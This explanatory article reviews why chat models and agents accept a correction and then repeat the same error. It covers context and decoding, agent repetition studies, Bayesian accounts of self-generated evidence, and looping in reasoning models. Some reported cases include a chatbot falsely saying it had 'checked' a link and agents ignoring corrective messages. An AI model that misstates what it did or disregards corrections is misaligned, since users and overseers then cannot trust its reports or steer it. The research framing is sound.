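# Apologize-then-repeat loops: why language models accept a correction and then make the same mistake again

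## What the loop looks like and how a chat model produces a reply

In an apologize-then-repeat loop, a user points out an AI chatbot's error, the chatbot acknowledges it, and its next answer contains the same error. The loop may last one round or many, and it tends to look like stubbornness to the user.

In an invented example, a user asks how many days there are from 3 March to 17 April. The chatbot replies, "There are 44 days from 3 March to 17 April." The user says this is wrong because March has 31 days, not 30. The chatbot answers, "You're right, and I apologize for the mistake. March has 31 days. There are 44 days from 3 March to 17 April." The correct figure is 45. The second reply includes the fact needed to correct the total but repeats the original answer.

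### From text to the next word

The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for". Their hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one word, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77 because the text now includes a word that the model itself produced.

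The model's units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but a twelve-word German title in the textbook is split into 27.

A model answers a question in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". Developers strengthen this tendency to answer by training the model further on instructions and good responses. For a chat, the software builds one long text from an opening instruction that the user usually does not see, the user's message, and markers that show who is speaking. The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next token, including its own earlier replies in the conversation.

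The model rereads this context from the start at each turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the API as stateless by default, so the programmer sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each request for text as independent. Both companies can store the conversation on their own servers, but this only changes who keeps the transcript, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. So when the chatbot in the example starts its second answer, the context contains the question, the sentence about 44 days and the user's objection. An earlier attempt is a wrong answer that is still in the context. It rarely drops out by itself because the context can be very long. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists one million tokens for Claude Opus 5, enough for several novels.

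Anthropic's guide for programmers also says that the programmer can write earlier replies in the history, so they need not have come from Claude. Researchers do this in replay experiments, inserting an answer of their choice into the context and measuring what the model writes next.

A correction only adds text to the context. It does not change the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting a model changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it runs. The sentence "March has 31 days" therefore has an effect only as one sentence among others, and only while it stays in the context. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes coaxing ChatGPT into apologizing for gardening advice it had never given, and points out that a new conversation starts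 without whatever "insight" the apology expressed. Some products carry notes from one chat into the next, but those notes also reach the model as text.

Earlier text influences the next token through attention. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads compare the current position with earlier ones, give each earlier position a weight, and mix its information into the current position in proportion to that weight. Different heads track different relations. Jurafsky and Martin describe heads that link a verb's object back to the verb, and others that link a later mention of a person ("her") to an earlier one ("she"). Another type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next.

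Suppose the second reply in the example has reached the words "There are". Attention can now draw on both "44 days" from the earlier attempt and "March has 31 days" from the correction. The correction doesn't remove the wrong answer from the context, and the weights determine how much each one influences the next word.

### Log-probability, nats and the choice of a token

Researchers measure how much an earlier attempt matters by comparing the probability of an answer with and without that attempt in the context. The probability of a string of tokens is the product of the probabilities of its parts. In the textbook's illustration, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products become tiny for long answers, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. For "all the", −0.82 plus −0.26 gives −1.08. This sum is called the log-probability and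 is measured in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, so an answer whose log-probability rises from −3.91 to −2.91 goes from a probability of 0.02 to 0.054.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) applied this measure to AI agents. An agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and decides what goes into its context. In six small models, the paper compared the probability of a faulty command before the attempt with its probability after the harness had recorded the attempt and the error message. The faulty command became more likely by about 1.03 nats per token, or a factor of 2.8 for each token. Over a whole command, the increase was 17.38 nats, a factor of roughly 35 million. A command can still be unlikely after that increase, since one that starts at one chance in a billion ends up at three or four in a hundred.

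Whether the model writes the command again also depends on decoding, the rule for choosing a token from the probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). It involves no chance, so the same context should give the same reply every time. Under greedy decoding, Gumaan's models reproduced the failed command token for token in 19% of cases after the failure was recorded, up from 0% before. The 0% is partly due to the study's design, because Gumaan made the faulty commands by altering correct ones instead of collecting the models' own mistakes.

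Chatbots more often use sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. It runs from 0 to 2 in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, and higher values make the output more random. The system raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the textbook's example rises from 0.44 to 0.58. At 2, it falls to 0.35, and the probability of the unlikely "that" rises from 0.08 to 0.15.

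Because a chat model samples its replies, a single repeated error or successful correction may be due to chance. The repeat rate, which is the share of new attempts that reproduce the earlier error, is more useful than any single result.

For many commercial models, a repeat rate is also the best measurement outsiders can get. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that changes the temperature from its default, according to Anthropic's migration guide. The OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, although one participant still got some from GPT-5.1. Measurements in nats therefore come mostly from models with public weights, which are often much smaller than the models most people talk to.

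### Three forms, and what counts as the same error

In the simplest form of the loop, the chatbot repeats the same words, such as "There are 44 days". It may also reword the answer but keep the underlying error, for example by apologizing and then offering "six weeks and two days", which is still 44 days. Code is prone to this because a chatbot can rename variables and tidy comments while leaving the faulty line unchanged. The chatbot may also alternate between two wrong answers. For example, it gives 44, accepts a correction and gives 46, then accepts another and returns to 44. Each reply differs from the one just before it, so the user has to look two answers back to notice the loop.

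A repeat rate depends heavily on which of these forms a study counts. Gumaan's strictest measure requires an exact token-for-token match, so it would miss "six weeks and two days". OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, part of a software package for running agents, is a little more lenient. By default it looks for the same action ending in an error three times, the same action and result occurring four times, or two action-and-result pairs alternating for six cycles. It ignores superficial differences such as timestamps, but it would still count a reworded command with the same flaw as a new action.

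Studies of conversation can also miss some repeated mistakes. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models mathematical word problems, questioned each answer once, and sorted the second answers into correct, wrong as before, and newly wrong. A different number that comes from the same faulty reasoning counts as newly wrong. Because each conversation contains only two answers, the study cannot show whether a model keeps alternating between answers.

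### Two look-alikes

In an apologize-then-repeat loop, the model concedes at once but repeats the error. A model that refuses to concede is a different case, though the user still gets the same wrong answer. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025, as Storyboard18 reported in *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Karpathy showed it news articles and images. Its replies dismissed them as fabrications and listed supposed giveaways, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up the date, it apologized and got the year right.

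Statistics can obscure this distinction. When Lachenmaier and colleagues challenged wrong answers to solvable problems, GPT-4o kept between 71.6% and 73.1% of them, while a DeepSeek model corrected between 62% and 70% of its own. The labels record only the final answer, so a kept answer may have followed a firm "yes, I am sure" or an apology. The challenges were also mild. One was "Are you sure?", and another proposed the number 36 regardless of the problem. GPT-4o's figure comes from few cases, because it had solved 97% of the solvable problems on the first try.

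The other look-alike occurs when a model gets stuck within a single reply and repeats the same sentence or phrase until it hits a length limit. This may well share a cause with the apologize-then-repeat loop, because in both the model predicts each token from text that includes its own earlier output. But here nobody has objected and the model has conceded nothing, so its context contains no correction to counter the repetition.

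### Three candidate explanations

One possible cause is copying from the context, where the earlier attempt makes its own wording more likely, whatever anyone says about it afterwards. Gumaan's method tests this by scoring the same answer in three contexts: with no earlier attempt, with the attempt followed by a neutral acknowledgement, and with the attempt marked as wrong. The copy effect is the change in log-probability from the first context to the second, and the correction effect is the change from the second to the third. The two add up to the total change, so a loop can arise even when the correction lowers the probability of the old answer, provided that copying raises it by more.

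Copying exact words doesn't easily explain "six weeks and two days". The model may carry over something broader than wording, such as a mistaken reading of the question. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models settled on an early misinterpretation and struggled to recover, and it suggests that models may rely too much on their own earlier mistakes.

The error may instead be a stored error, which comes from the weights alone. If training has left a model with a strong tendency to count March as 30 days, it will answer 44 when it first sees the question and may well answer 44 again after an apology. The natural check is a clean start, which means asking again in a context without the earlier attempt. The error should become rarer if copying caused it, but a stored error should come back. Under greedy decoding it must come back, because the context is identical to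 the original one and so produces the same answer.

Both causes can operate in the same conversation. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), an eight-model follow-up to Gumaan's study, shows why a move's probability before the attempt matters. Greedy decoding never produced some of the failed moves before they appeared in the record, but produced 22% of them afterwards, which points to copying. Other failed moves were already likely. The record made them less likely, but greedy decoding still repeated 38% of them. A user who saw only the repeated move could not tell the two situations apart.

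The remaining possible explanation is that the model aims to keep its answer. It would internally represent the answer as something to preserve and choose words that preserve it. This is roughly what people mean when they call a chatbot stubborn. Such an aim doesn't easily explain the apology, unless the apology serves to placate the user. The explanation does make two distinct predictions. The aim should attach to the content of the answer, so the model should keep giving the same answer even when the harness replaces the exact wording of its earlier attempt with a description. The model should also preserve its own answers more than answers that a researcher has written into the history under its name, at least where it can tell the difference.

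## Reports from deployed chatbots and agents

Apologize-then-repeat loops are easy to recognize but hard to count, because a person usually has to read a chat log to find them. Agent logs are easier to search because agents act through commands, and a simple program can check whether two commands match. Most of the available frequency figures therefore come from agents. In these cases, an error message usually takes the place of the user's objection, and the agent may not apologize at all.

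### What a quarter of a million chats can tell us

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai, sampled between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They found "friction", meaning anything that hinders the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. This category is much broader than repeated errors and includes vague requests, misunderstandings and web links that the model could not open. The most common source, in 42% of the conversations with friction, was an unclear request that the model misread. Hallucination, the invention of false facts, was the source in 8.3%.

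Among conversations in which users corrected a factual error, 76.8% had a productive outcome. This is the study's closest figure to a measure of the loop, but the study doesn't report how often models repeated a corrected error. "Productive" describes how the friction turned out overall, including whether it led to clarification or learning, so the other 23.2% can't be counted as loops. A conversation could still count as productive if the model repeated its error twice and got the answer right on the third try, and an unproductive one might contain a different error each time.

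The analysis also provides little evidence about clean starts, because it could not follow users who opened a new chat. Users restarted in 0.8% of the conversations with friction, but this figure only covers restarts within the same chat thread, where the earlier attempt normally stays in the context.

The researchers also could not go back and count repeated errors by hand. Claude answered their questions about each conversation, and they saw only the resulting categories and percentages (Anthropic, 2026). This protects users' privacy but makes a misclassified conversation hard to catch. Shao and colleagues had refined each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, until the model's labels agreed with their own. But Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

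### Loops in individual transcripts

In the linguistics master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) looked for apologize-then-repeat loops in WildChat's public ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal kept 97,729 English conversations that had at least six messages and no blocks of code, then searched for two consecutive replies that each had "apolog" in the first fifty words. Erdal read 161 matches and found 19 conversations in which the user kept objecting to an error. Other searches brought the total to 24.

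Dividing 24 by 97,729 would not give a useful rate, because the search could miss loops in which the model conceded without apologizing, and Erdal deliberately left out code. The chatbots in Erdal's data ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

The thesis takes its title from a user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop. After a wrong link, the user asked for the one on Acer's Japanese site. ChatGPT apologized and gave another wrong link. When the user complained again, it apologized again and suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked". Erdal points out that it had never checked anything. A model that doesn't know an address may invent a plausible one whenever someone asks, so it can repeat this failure without copying its earlier answer, and the wrong address can differ each time.

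Erdal also reproduces an exchange in which the researchers Pütz and Esposito tested a chatbot. They asked whether 9791 is a prime number, and the model said no. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologized and said, correctly, that 9791 is prime. They asked whether it was now sure, and it apologized again and went back to saying that 9791 is not prime. This is the alternating form of the loop, but the researchers never told the model which answer was wrong. A tendency to change its answer whenever a user expresses doubt would explain both changes.

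There is no seahorse emoji, but when users asked for one, chatbots would often promise it, print a fish or a horse, say that this was wrong, and try again, sometimes many times in a single reply. This behavior, which attracted attention in 2025, shows that the loop can occur when the model corrects itself without any objection from the user. It is weak evidence that models repeat mistakes by copying them from the context, because the model would fail even with no earlier attempts to copy. The failed attempts might still affect how long it keeps trying.

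The term "False-Correction Loop" comes from a 2025 case report by Hiroko Konishi about an extended conversation with one chatbot. The model described a document it had not read, apologized when Konishi challenged the details, and then invented more. The report is a useful description of the pattern, but one user's transcript isn't enough to establish how often other users would get the same result, or whether the inventions would have stopped in a new chat.

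### How often agents repeat themselves

Four studies give figures for agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by government-backed institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. In part of the exercise, two unnamed models, E and F, had to solve hacking puzzles. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that write and run code through a command line. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) examines programmers' real sessions with coding agents at Meta. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks at how a small model with four billion weights fails when it operates websites from screenshots.

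| Study | What counts as repetition | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | The same tool with identical arguments, at least three turns in a row | 12.4% of Model F's samples and 28.9% of Model E's |
| Zhao and colleagues | Essentially the same failed strategy for most of the run after recovery has become impossible | 15% of failed runs |
| Nanda and colleagues | An AI classifier's judgment that the agent is stuck, for example after three similar tool calls in a row | 5.21% of sessions |
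| Tang and colleagues | At least four ineffective clicks on one spot, three returns to the previous page, or five scrolls at the end | 71% of 100 runs |

These rates are not directly comparable. The Meta figure is the only one from everyday work, and its denominator includes sessions that went well. Zhao and colleagues' 15% excludes successful runs. The 71% comes from a small model on a demanding benchmark, under a definition that includes a lot of ordinary browsing behavior.

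The 71% figure may overstate how often the agent got stuck. It combines 29% of runs with repeated clicks, 22% with repeated returns to an earlier page, and 20% that ended in scrolling, but a person comparing products might easily go back three times without being stuck. Also, only 11 of the 100 runs count as completed, while the same model succeeded on 33.3% of the benchmark's tasks. Either the sample contained unusually many failures or the sorting rule put some successful runs into the repetition categories.

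The setup may make the clicking worse. At each step, the model receives the current screenshot and a list of its previous actions, but no earlier screenshots. If a click has no effect, the page looks the same as before. The model gets no message about this, so it has to work out from the list that it has already clicked there and that nothing happened.

Seah and colleagues use a much stricter definition and describe agents that meet it as unable to process feedback. Not all of their examples support that reading. In one, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be a sensible way to move through a text-based game. In an example of repeated reasoning, the agent tried to give up, got no response from the system, and tried again to give up. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Model E repeated itself more,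 so such faults don't easily explain the difference between the two models.

Persistence might explain some of the difference in repeated commands, because an agent that stops early has fewer chances to issue the same command again. Under the standard instructions, Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs and Model E fewer than 10%. But Model E also repeated its reasoning far more. Two consecutive passages of reasoning had a word overlap above 75% in 55.3% of Model E's samples, compared with 3.6% of Model F's. Word overlap here is the number of words that appear in both passages divided by the number that appear in either.

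An agent can stop repeating a bad command and still write other bad ones. When the testers raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it wrote about 142% more distinct tool messages, but its average score on the puzzles fell by about 39%.

### What agents do after an error

Zhao and colleagues followed errors through 1,184 failed agent runs, using seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. With the help of an AI draft, two people marked each run's decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined the failure, and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16, and in between the agent often had little evidence that anything was wrong.

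Once recovery was no longer possible, 15% of the failed runs mostly repeated the same approach. Another 24% went into repairing the wrong problem. In these runs the agent tried different fixes but kept the same wrong diagnosis, which would also look to an observer like a failure to learn from mistakes. These runs wasted the most steps, a median of 21 after recovery became impossible, compared with 17 for runs that repeated one approach. Only 18% of failed runs stopped promptly.

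One run comes close to an apologize-then-repeat loop. A Gemini agent was setting up a shared folder and some user accounts. It tried `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error message that `sudo` was not installed. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission. After two more failures, it wrote that `sudo` was off-limits and that it would create the accounts without it. Its next command still used `sudo` and was identical to the one that had just failed. Like the chatbot in the date example, the agent stated the right change but did not make it.

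Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, because an error message that points to an easy fix makes the agent more likely both to respond and to succeed.

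The Meta study tested Wink, a second AI system that reads an agent's record every few steps and, if it detects misbehavior, adds a message telling the agent how to change course. Nanda and colleagues counted an agent as recovered if the misbehavior did not recur in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. For reasoning problems, the category that includes loops, agents recovered in 94.3% of conversations with one intervention and 73.8% of those with several.

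The 90% recovery rate overstates how well the corrective messages work. It covers only conversations that needed one intervention, and a conversation is more likely to need only one if the first one works. Some agents also recovered before a delayed message reached them. In a separate, more informative comparison on live traffic, 18.61% of checks found some kind of misbehavior with detection alone, compared with 15.14% with corrective messages. The messages helped, but much less than the 90% rate might suggest.

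Across all types of misbehavior, about 15% of the trajectories that received a correction ended without a recovery. The researchers read a random subset of these and found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37% of them. If the subset is typical, agents ignored the correction in roughly 6% of all the trajectories that received one.

Following instructions better does not seem to guarantee fewer loops. In the Meta data, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of sessions, compared with 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus got into loops in 3.59% of sessions, compared with 2.18% for Sonnet. The comparison was not controlled, and programmers may have given Opus harder work.

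### Why a count of repetitions does not reveal the cause

When an agent issues the same failed command twice, it may be copying its first attempt or repeating an error stored in the model. A log doesn't show which, because it doesn't record what the agent would have done without the first attempt.

Both explanations predict more repetition after more failures, so finding that pattern doesn't settle which is right. Hard tasks produce more stored errors and also fill the context with earlier attempts. In the multi-country exercise, for example, failed runs under the standard instructions averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28, and an AI reader flagged repeated actions much more often on the harder puzzles.

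Seah and colleagues ran each of their 79 puzzles ten times, starting fresh each time. A wrong command that appeared early in most of those runs would probably be a stored error, because the agent could not have copied it from a previous run. Their repetition count compares only consecutive turns within a run, so it does not use this evidence.

To test whether copying explains the repeated `sudo` command, researchers could go back to the point just before the repeat, remove the failed attempts from the record but keep the fact that `sudo` is missing, and have the model write its next command many times. If `sudo` appeared as often as it does with the failed attempts left in, copying could not be the main reason for the repeat.

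## Why text predictors repeat themselves: theory and tests on plain text

The agent that reissued its `sudo` command still had the failed command in its context. A system trained to predict text might repeat an error that is still in its context, and the reason applies to plain documents as much as to chats and agent logs.

### An error is evidence about the writer

A language model learns from text that people wrote, and people's errors tend to cluster. Someone who writes that March has 30 days on the first page of a report will probably make the same mistake on the third. A good text predictor therefore has to treat an error as evidence about the source of the text and predict that more errors will follow.

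Suppose a text comes either from a careful source, which gets an answer wrong 5% of the time, or from a confused source, which gets it wrong 60% of the time. Before any text appears, the predictor assigns a 90% probability to the careful source and 10% to the confused one. The chance that the first answer is wrong is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.105.

Now the first answer turns out to be wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the probability of each source by the chance that the source gives a wrong answer. The results are 0.045 for the careful source and 0.060 for the confused one. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.43 and 0.57. The chance of another error is now 0.43 × 0.05 + 0.57 × 0.60, or about 0.36.

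| Errors so far | Probability that the source is confused | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The chance rises steeply, then levels off at 0.60, the confused source's own error rate. One error multiplies the odds that the source is confused by 12, while a correct answer divides them by only about 2.4, so it takes almost three correct answers to cancel one error.

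The same calculation works for a particular error. The confused source might be a person who believes that March has 30 days and would write "44 days" in one place and "six weeks and two days" in another. A predictor that infers such a source gives both phrases a higher probability.

### Why a system's own output is different

This reasoning is sound when somebody else wrote the text, but it fails when the predictor wrote the text itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize, so a model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. Then the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's,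 it will predict a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, even though the real chance is one half.

The mistake comes down to one factor in Bayes' rule. Take a text of three words in which a user wrote x₁ and x₃ and the model wrote x₂, and let θ stand for whatever is hidden about the source, such as its knowledge or intentions. A predictor that treats all three words alike computes

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

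Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should drop the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁), because its own word came from its prediction and provides no evidence about θ. They keep the last factor, so the model can still learn from how the user responded to what it wrote.

In the example with the careful and confused sources, the factor that drops out is the error rate, 0.05 or 0.60. The odds stay at 90 to 10 however many errors the system has already made, and the chance of another error stays at 0.105, the same as at a clean start. An earlier attempt followed by a neutral acknowledgement would therefore produce no copy effect.

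A user who has seen a chatbot answer "44 days" has good reason to expect the same answer again, because the error may be stored in the weights. But the weights already shape the model's prediction, so a model that also updates on its own answer counts the same tendency twice.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the consequences with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the model imitated an expert who picked the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a bad machine in two of three runs. In one run it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When it ignored its own choices and learned only from the payouts, it played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run.

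The model kept picking machine 3 after losing because its own picks counted for more than the losses. The expert picks the best machine six times as often as any particular bad one, so each time the model picked machine 3, the odds that machine 3 was the best rose sixfold against any other machine. A loss then cut those odds to a third, so they still doubled over a losing round.

The paper opens with an imagined conversation that resembles an apologize-then-repeat loop. A fast-food chatbot announces cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that the menu is tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again when asked. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's own sentences entering the context as ordinary evidence. That can't be the full explanation, because by the time the user asks again, the chatbot has mentioned tacos as often as cheeseburgers. Something else, such as a stored preference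 for cheeseburgers, would have to make that answer more likely.

The extra factor changes little if the user's messages already make the hidden facts clear, but it can change a lot if the messages are ambiguous. For example, a user who writes "March has 31 days, so it's 45" leaves the model much less to infer than one who writes "that's wrong". All of this describes what a correct system would do, and we need measurements to find out what language models actually do.

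### What happens when a sentence appears again

The finding that repetition makes further repetition more likely comes mainly from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They wanted to explain why models using greedy decoding so often get stuck repeating one sentence. Their model, trained on Wikipedia articles, described a lunar crater and then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. The training articles don't obviously explain this, since only about 0.02% of their sentences repeat the one before.

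The researchers repeated each sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model assigned to every token in every copy. For example, in "I love oranges. I love oranges.", they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They used three collections of 1,000 sentences each, drawn from Wikipedia articles, books, and meaningless strings of random tokens.

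For each copy, Xu and colleagues calculated the average probability of its tokens, the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the first copy, and the share that had also become the model's most probable choice, which greedy decoding would write. In all three collections, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable after a single earlier appearance. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. This rise in a passage's probability each time it appears in the context is called self-reinforcement.

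Repetition raised the probability of a sentence most when the sentence was already likely. Real sentences reached a high plateau after a few copies, while the probability of random strings rose more slowly. When the researchers split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding favors probable sentences, so it tends to produce the ones most prone to repetition. By the same logic, a model should repeat its own confident mistake more readily than an odd error inserted by a researcher.

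The averages combine the model's tendency to start repeating a sentence with its tendency to finish one, and the difference matters for chats. The first token determines whether the sentence starts again, and the later tokens are easy to predict once it has. A high average could therefore mean that the model readily finishes an old sentence without being especially likely to begin it.

The rise and plateau look like the numbers in the table above, but they don't strongly support the careful-and-confused story. A string of random tokens contains no factual error that would suggest a confused writer. A predictor could instead infer that the text is a repetitive kind, such as song lyrics or a computer log, and would then be right to predict more repetition. Almost any theory in which the model picks up on patterns in its context would predict a curve of this shape.

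In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) looked for the same effect in text that the model GPT2-XL had written without such forced repetition. They counted four-token runs that reappeared with a higher average probability than the previous time. Relative to the length of the text, the count was 37.8% under greedy decoding and 1.7% under a common form of sampling. The gap overstates the difference in reinforcement because greedy text contains more repeated runs to count. The researchers had no evidence on models larger than GPT2-XL, which has fewer than two billion parameters.

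*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports the same effect in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repetitions in both models they tested. Because the experimenters chose the word and the number of insertions, a stored habit of saying "purple" can't explain the increase.

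### Does the cause lie in the training text or in the network?

Researchers disagree about where this tendency comes from. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blamed "the traits of our language itself". They simplified a language model to a table that gives the probability of each word after each other word. They called a word high-inflow if it has a high probability of following many other words. Generated text often returns to these words, and each time it may repeat the same sequence. They derived upper limits on the average probability of repetition and showed that one of these limits rises with inflow.

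Their simplification leaves out the effect that Xu and colleagues measured. Greedy decoding from a table of word pairs can get stuck in a loop, but repeating a sentence doesn't make it more probable. In the table, "oranges" has the same probability after "love" whether the sentence has appeared once or fifty times.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, made a stronger case that repetitive training text causes repetition. They sorted each of five text collections into six parts, from least to most repetitive, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more, and their output contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training data.

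They then trained models on complete collections while hiding some repeated phrases from the attention mechanism, so the model had to predict the next words without them. On the Wikipedia articles, this reduced the share of word pairs in the model's text that duplicated earlier pairs from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 38.3%. The share in human text was 3.6%. This is good causal evidence that models learn to repeat from training on repetitive text.

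The treatment also made the model worse at predicting real text, because repetition is often informative. An article about generals will mention generals again. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier appearances of such topic words from an ordinary model, it gave the later ones noticeably lower probabilities. They regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of this useful reliance on earlier words.

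Newer models also show the influence of data, though the evidence is less clear. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2's share of duplicate word pairs fell from 47.8% to 15.1% after further training on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. When they instead trained it on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia articles, the share rose to 54.1%. The two sets differ in many other ways, so repetition may not explain all of the gap. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that reads text byte by byte. Its repetition on a long Chinese task fell from 20% of attempts to none after training on 200 clean examples. But the paper attributes the repetition partly to the byte format, which is a property of the model rather than its training text.

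A September 2026 comparison of 17 models suggests that training text cannot be the only factor. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave each model two random tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, showing the model only the latest two tokens each time. She then counted how many of 96 such starts ended in a single token repeated forever. Two of the models, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, are similar in size and learned from the same text collection, the Pile, but Pythia ended up repeating one token in 43% of starts and GPT-Neo in 5%. The difference between the two families persisted in versions many times larger.

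For most of these models, across both families, the most common endpoint was a line break. Pythia stayed there because its most probable token after two line breaks was another line break, while GPT-Neo moved on to other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the models go and something in the network determines whether they stay. The study also tested the high-inflow theory by comparing each model's most common endpoint with words of similar frequency. The endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one of 13 models, which counts against inflow as the explanation.

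This comparison can't overturn the training experiments, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. The families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and other details, any of which might be responsible. A two-token window is also much shorter than a chat, and with a window of 16 tokens, four of six models no longer got stuck on a single token.

The two explanations are compatible. A network can learn to copy because copying helps it predict repetitive text, and its design and training affect how strongly it copies, through parts such as induction heads. For a user stuck in a loop, the dispute over training data matters less than whether the model would repeat the error if the earlier attempt were removed from the conversation, and the plain-text studies don't test that.

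### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less common as models grew and developers trained them on instructions, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine such models problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They used this strict definition because, when they required only ten appearances of a ten-token run, nearly all the extra cases they checked were harmless reuse of a formula.

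All the models looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. Under greedy decoding, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate the output of a larger "teacher" model, could loop far more than their teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A distilled model that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause.

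Difficulty also affected looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. This fits earlier experiments by Ivgi and colleagues (2024). *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes them as showing that, as uncertainty grows, models move from correct facts to invented ones, then to garbled text, and finally to exact repetition. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

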